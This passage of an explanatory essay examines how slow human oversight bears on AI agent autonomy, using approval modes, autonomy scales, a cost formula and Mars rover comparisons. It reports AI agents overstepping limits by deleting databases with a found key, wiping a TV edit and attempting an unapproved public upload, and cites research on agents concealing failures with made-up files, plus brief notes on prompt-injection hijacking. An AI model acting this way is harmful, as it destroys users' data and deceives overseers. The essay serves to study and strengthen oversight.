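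| Limits on permissions | Actions outside the limits | Actions inside them | Changes the limits keep reversible, such as edits to a copy |
| Review afterwards | Use of the finished result | All the work | Anything still in draft |
| Questions from the agent | The step in question | Everything the agent doesn't ask about | Choices still open when it asks |

In theory, approving each action gives the overseer the most control. But if each approval takes ten seconds, the agent in the example takes 120 actions in half an hour instead of 360, and none while the overseer is away. Anthropic also found that approving each action becomes less practical as jobs get longer. A person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes counted human involvement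 where there was none.

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of hundreds, and people seem to take it more seriously. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, so the higher rate doesn't show that people catch danger more often. A plan can also leave out important details. For example, a plan to "remove duplicate records" sounds harmless, but it may leave the agent to decide what counts as a duplicate.

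Permission limits work while the overseer is asleep because the computer enforces them. For example, they can let an agent read a database but not delete from it. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A fixed rule against sending files outside the company would also have blocked it.

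Many users set their AI agents' limits too loosely for supervisory control. By June 2026, about 5 per cent of command-line users of Claude Code had allowed it to run any command without asking. Another 43 per cent had allowed it to run programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

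Reviewing an agent's output afterwards works well when the output stays in draft. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, has agents work on research problems overnight and prepare code changes for engineers to review in the morning. An agent that acted every five seconds would take 5,760 actions in eight hours, but the engineers can concentrate on the proposed changes and reject any before they reach the main code. However, they can't take back a message an agent sent overnight or recover computing time it wasted.

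An agent's questions bring in the overseer only when the agent detects that it needs help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and to ask for approval before acting in 11 per cent. But an agent may fail to detect that it needs help, as the robotaxis did when they drove into a construction closure. A question can also hold up the work. If the agent asks at 11 pm and the overseer answers at 8 am, that step waits nine hours.

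### Autonomy scales for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed scales for describing how independently an agent works. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. It adopts a newer one from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines each level by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
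|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Acts on the user's commands |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works with the user, who can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | Involves the user only for failures, high risks or required approvals |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything itself, while the user can watch or switch it off |

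Other scales use similar numbers and words for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an older one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. At level 2 of the Morris scale, the "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it, while at L3 of this scale the consultant is the person, and the agent leads. A company that described its product as "consultant level" could mean either.

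*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has six levels, L0 to L5, and puts the main change at L3, where the agent can decide when to hand control back to a person. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels for programming work, AL0 to AL4, based on how authority passes from people to AI, and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

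The scale based on the user's role is the most useful for planning oversight, because it shows when a person must be available. At L4, that person must answer approval requests, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as a problem designers still have to solve. Anthropic's test with paid testers shows how serious that problem can be.

The human's role alone doesn't determine how long the agent waits or how far it can go wrong. An agent is at L4 whether its approver answers in ten seconds or the next morning. At L5, an off switch limits the damage only if someone notices the problem in time to use it, and an observer who checks every half hour may be 360 actions late.

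## Does slow oversight justify more autonomy for AI agents?

Because answers from Earth were slow, engineers moved decisions into the Mars rovers. A similar argument for AI agents goes like this:

1. Waiting for an overseer costs time and money.
2. Some events finish before an overseer can respond.
3. Therefore the agent should decide more for itself.

Both premises are often true, but the conclusion follows only if the agent's own decisions are good enough that acting alone would do less damage on average than waiting. A hospital porter who can't reach a surgeon for an hour isn't qualified to operate, even if the delay is terrible for the patient. Whether an agent meets this condition depends on the action, so it might be fit to rename files unsupervised but not to delete them.

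The missing premise is hard to establish for rare disasters. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials would take about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. An agent that failed exactly once in 1,000 on average would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure over 1,000 such decisions.

### The case for slowing down

Slow oversight can also be an argument for restricting an agent instead of giving it more autonomy. If the overseers can't keep up, they can slow the agent down, much as lowering the gain steadies a delayed control loop. They can also give it a narrower task or decide not to use it.

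Suppose ten agents each send 12 requests an hour and one reviewer needs a minute for each request. Two hours of review work arrive every hour, so the backlog grows by an hour's work every hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests have waited, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Pausing five agents would stop the backlog from growing. The framework also lets automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, which leaves reviewers more time for irreversible or unusual ones.

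Official advice already includes narrowing the agent's task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes case studies from Singapore's government framework for AI agents in which the agent is not allowed to take the riskiest actions and is first deployed only on low-risk systems.

A slow or narrow agent may not be worth having. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work by themselves. But the company that wants to use the agent bears these drawbacks, while a mistaken payment or a leaked file may hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The paper also warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks might not work well on agents, which weakens the case for letting an agent run and stopping it if something goes wrong.

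An agent doesn't have to stop all its work while it waits for an answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding only the steps that depend on an unanswered request and letting the others continue. When the answer comes, the system checks the held steps against current data before running them. If two of an agent's ten equally valuable tasks depend on the answer, holding only those two delays about a fifth as much work as stopping all ten.

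### Comparing the losses

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, compare acting and waiting by taking the expected quality of a decision and subtracting the cost of waiting for it. A simplified version needs five quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent decides wrongly and q the chance that the overseer does. H is the harm from a wrong decision, u is the share of that harm that nobody can undo, and D is the cost of the delay. Then:

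loss from acting now = p × H × u

loss from waiting = D + q × H × u

Waiting is better if (p − q) × H × u is greater than D. The table shows several variations on the starting case, with q fixed at 1 per cent.

| Case | p | H | u | D | Loss from acting | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | $10,000 | 10% | $60 | $50 | $70 | Act |
| Less reliable agent | 15% | $10,000 | 10% | $60 | $150 | $70 | Wait |
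| Greater harm | 5% | $100,000 | 10% | $60 | $500 | $160 | Wait |
| Nothing is reversible | 5% | $10,000 | 100% | $60 | $500 | $160 | Wait |
| Cheaper delay | 5% | $10,000 | 10% | $20 | $50 | $30 | Wait |
| Irreversible but urgent | 5% | $10,000 | 100% | $600 | $500 | $700 | Act |

A slow overseer affects only D. If each hour of waiting costs $20, acting becomes better than waiting in the starting case once the answer takes more than 2 hours. If nothing is reversible, the threshold rises to 20 hours. Slower oversight therefore strengthens the case for acting, but an increase in permanent harm can easily outweigh this effect.

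Acting can also be better than waiting and still lose money. If the job in the starting case is worth only $40, the company loses money either way, so it shouldn't give the agent the job. Narrowing the task by limiting the agent's permissions might change that. If the limit halved the possible harm, acting would cost $25 on average and the job would be worth doing.

The overseer's error rate also matters. In Anthropic's test, paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, so waiting hours for such unreliable review would gain very little. An automatic check or a more alert reviewer would help more than a faster reply.

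The average loss is a poor measure of a risk that could bankrupt a company or kill someone. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million works out to an average loss of $1,000, but a company that could not survive losing $10 million should not treat the risk as a $1,000 expense.

### A draft, a database and a spreading fault

Editing a draft is usually a good task to leave to an agent, provided the editor keeps a copy the agent can't reach. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work disappeared. In the formula, u rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent because of where the files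 were, although the task was still editing.

Deleting a live database is seldom urgent and may do permanent harm, so an agent should normally wait. In April 2026, a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). The agent was doing a routine task for a startup, PocketOS, when it found an access key in the code, according to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' site. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted it and its backups.

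In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking the live system for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers another, alleged case involving Claude Code.

News stories show that an agent can destroy data before anyone looks, though they can't show how often this happens. The possibility of harm before anyone looks is the second premise of the argument from delay, but here it supports giving the agent less authority. Even an overseer who responded within a minute would have been too late to stop a nine-second deletion, so the check has to come before the action.

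*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental system that checks whether an action needs the user's approval before taking it. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model evaluates each click to determine whether it needs approval. This saves the user's attention for actions that matter, but it depends on the labels being correct and on the model classifying doubtful cases well.

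The argument that delay justifies autonomy is strongest when a fault is spreading. Suppose a faulty program has corrupted 10 of a company's computers, the number doubles every ten minutes, and each computer costs $100 to restore. If an overseer takes an hour to answer, the fault will reach 640 computers, and restoring the extra 630 will cost $63,000. The agent could instead disconnect the affected computers at once, which would cost $2,000 in lost work whether or not the fault was real. Disconnecting them is the better choice if the chance of a real fault is above 2,000 ÷ 63,000, or about 3 per cent.

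The same urgency doesn't justify erasing the computers, because disconnecting them stops the spread and leaves the overseer free to choose a repair, much as safe mode does for a spacecraft's controllers. The agent also needs a limit on how many computers it may disconnect, because a false alarm could otherwise shut down the whole company. If the agent is causing the fault, a separate system has to stop it.

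### Buying time

Scerri and Tambe's group learned about the choice between waiting for a user and acting alone from Electric Elves, a system they used themselves at the University of Southern California. It gave each researcher a software agent, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user for presentations. An early version of Friday learned from examples which decisions to leave to the user. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, which left colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

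The researchers added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday decided by itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation the user didn't want to give. The five-minute rule applied the argument from delay in its simplest form, because it gave Friday authority whenever the user was slow, however poor Friday's decision was likely to be.

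When it was unclear whether the user would reach a meeting, the later version of Friday could also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes and keep waiting for an answer. Postponing annoyed the other attendees, but less than a wrong cancellation or the user not showing up. The early version had once delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. To avoid repeating this, the later version compared whole sequences of actions, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting and then deciding.

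Scerri and colleagues report that this version made thousands of sensible decisions over several months, but this is their own assessment, and the system arranged meetings, where mistakes mostly caused embarrassment. The researchers also let users forbid particular actions, which they thought would make the method more suitable for jobs with serious consequences.

### What carries over from Mars

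Several features of rover operations would work well for AI agents. Perseverance stops if it tilts past a fixed limit, and a program outside an agent can similarly block any command that would delete more than 100 records. People give the rover waypoints and forbidden zones, and they can restrict an agent to a single folder and set a spending limit. They can also test an agent's plan on a copy of its database, as rover teams test commands in a simulator.

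The success of rovers is much weaker evidence that a general agent will make good decisions within its limits. A rover can drive, move its arm and use its instruments, but AutoNav can't invent a new kind of action. An agent that writes and runs programs can do almost anything its computer allows, including things that nobody thought to forbid. For example, PocketOS's agent reached the live database with a key it found during other work.

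A rover's objectives are also easier to state than an AI agent's. "Reach this waypoint without tilting more than 24 degrees" leaves little room for misunderstanding, but an agent could easily misread "Tidy up the customer database" and do the wrong job. Checks that test only whether each command ran correctly will not detect this mistake.

Perseverance's planner went through two years of major tests before it took over the rover's schedule, and the team relaxed AutoNav's tilt limit only after three years of driving. A company may change the model behind its agent several times a year and use the agent for jobs that no test covered. Results from the old model and jobs then provide little evidence about p for the new ones.

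Unlike a Mars rover, an agent that reads email or web pages may encounter text that an attacker wrote to deceive it. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that a malicious outsider could hijack an agent and instruct it to hand over confidential information. An error rate from ordinary tests doesn't apply to such attacks, because the attacker looks for inputs that make the agent fail. Slow oversight makes the attacks more dangerous, because the attacker can strike while the overseer is asleep.

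An agent can also mislead the person who checks it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid failures by making up files or replacing sources they couldn't reach. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and agents trained on those approvals produce more such summaries. An overseer who wants to know what an agent did should therefore compare its summary with the raw log.

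Unlike a mission team, a company can often remove most of the delay, for example by hiring a night shift or starting the agent in the morning. If it chose slow oversight to save money, it can't treat the delay as unavoidable and use it to justify giving the agent more authority.

### Full autonomy or graduated delegation

In a 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues set out five levels of agent, from models whose output has no effect on which part of a program runs next to models that write and run new code. They reviewed research, products and news reports, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and recommended systems that leave people some control.

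The review's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for a human check before an irreversible act, especially if the person has independent information. It is less useful for deciding how much an agent may do with a spreadsheet. The review as a whole is better evidence of the direction of the risks than of their size.

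Some supporters of full autonomy hope that very capable systems could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such systems. The reply is convincing on this point, because an agent could do a great deal of research on either problem without the power to override every limit.

The proposal is hard to apply because the paper describes full autonomy in two ways. Its text describes systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", while its table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. A coding agent confined to a test computer meets the table's description but not the text's. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which can be true only under a strict definition. A ban based on the table would cover many current uses of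 coding agents, though most current uses would be allowed if the ban followed the text.

Supporters of graduated delegation want to extend an agent's authority step by step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action in a long job. It recommends human decisions at predetermined points, chosen according to risk and reversibility. It also says autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", with fewer approvals for agents that have shown they are reliable.

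Developers may also worry that an agent is too cautious. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, lists two faults that are relevant here: checking in unnecessarily on simple tasks, and taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. It leaves the cases in between to the model's judgement, so a company that uses the model still needs its own limits.

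It is hard to tell whether an agent has earned more autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue that the skill and attention of people who oversee agents can fade, as Bainbridge described. A long run of approvals may therefore mean either that the agent is reliable or that the overseer has stopped reading its work. They suggest planting known errors in the work to see whether the overseer catches them, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends much the same test. Mitchell and colleagues also favour limiting what the agent may do without approval and reviewing related changes together instead of one at a time.

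Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people learned how far to trust search engines, so they may adapt to agents too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say a tired person may not read them. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, partly because developers train models on ratings from people whose attention may be failing. Some of their evidence of lasting harm to people's thinking is weak because it comes from early studies and personal accounts. But a tired overseer's approval is a poor measure of an agent's reliability even if the tiredness passes overnight, so their point about approvals doesn't depend on that evidence.

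Neither camp wants agents to work without limits, so the two disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Those limits matter more when oversight is slow. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question what happens after someone uses the emergency off switch on an agent at its highest level of autonomy.

### Learners that ask for help

Computer scientists have studied mathematically the related question of whether an agent can learn a job safely by asking for help, and ask less often as it learns. An agent can't learn safely by trial and error alone. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting failure. It can't tell them apart until it has tried one, and by then it may have failed permanently.

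*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mentor can solve this problem under certain conditions. At each step, the agent may ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, from the same start. With the paper's algorithm, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, so over a long enough time the agent does almost as well per step as the mentor and asks for help at a shrinking share of steps.

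The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action, and if none is close enough, it asks the mentor. This works only if similar situations call for similar actions and the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The agent must also see its whole situation and know a family of rules that includes the mentor's. Few office AI agents meet all these conditions.

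The proof also assumes that the mentor answers immediately. The agent sees the answer before it chooses its action for that step, and nothing changes in between. Because the proof includes the number of questions but no penalty for waiting, it can't show that an agent should act when its overseer is slow.

In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so an agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of them. If each of 1,000 wrong guesses carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding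 one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

For simpler rules, they give an algorithm that is safe in the long run but may have to ask many questions. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions grows roughly as the number of steps raised to the power (4n + 1) / (4n + 2). Leaving out constants and slower-growing factors, a million steps would allow about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. An overseer who took an hour per answer would need more than 11 years of continuous work to answer 100,000 questions.

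Late information does less harm if it concerns past decisions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tests a system that either labels an image itself or passes it to a person whose accuracy changes over time. The system can use feedback on the person's earlier answers to decide when to pass them an image. When the person's accuracy changed as it had during training, withholding this feedback entirely reduced overall accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. But this feedback only helps the system choose whom to rely on, whereas an agent about to delete a database needs the answer to its present question.

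The 2025 proof can still apply to a slow mentor if the agent can pause and its situation stays the same until the answer arrives. A parked rover or an agent with an unsent email is often close to this. The proof does not cover a fault that keeps spreading during the pause. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a high-stakes use has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that use.
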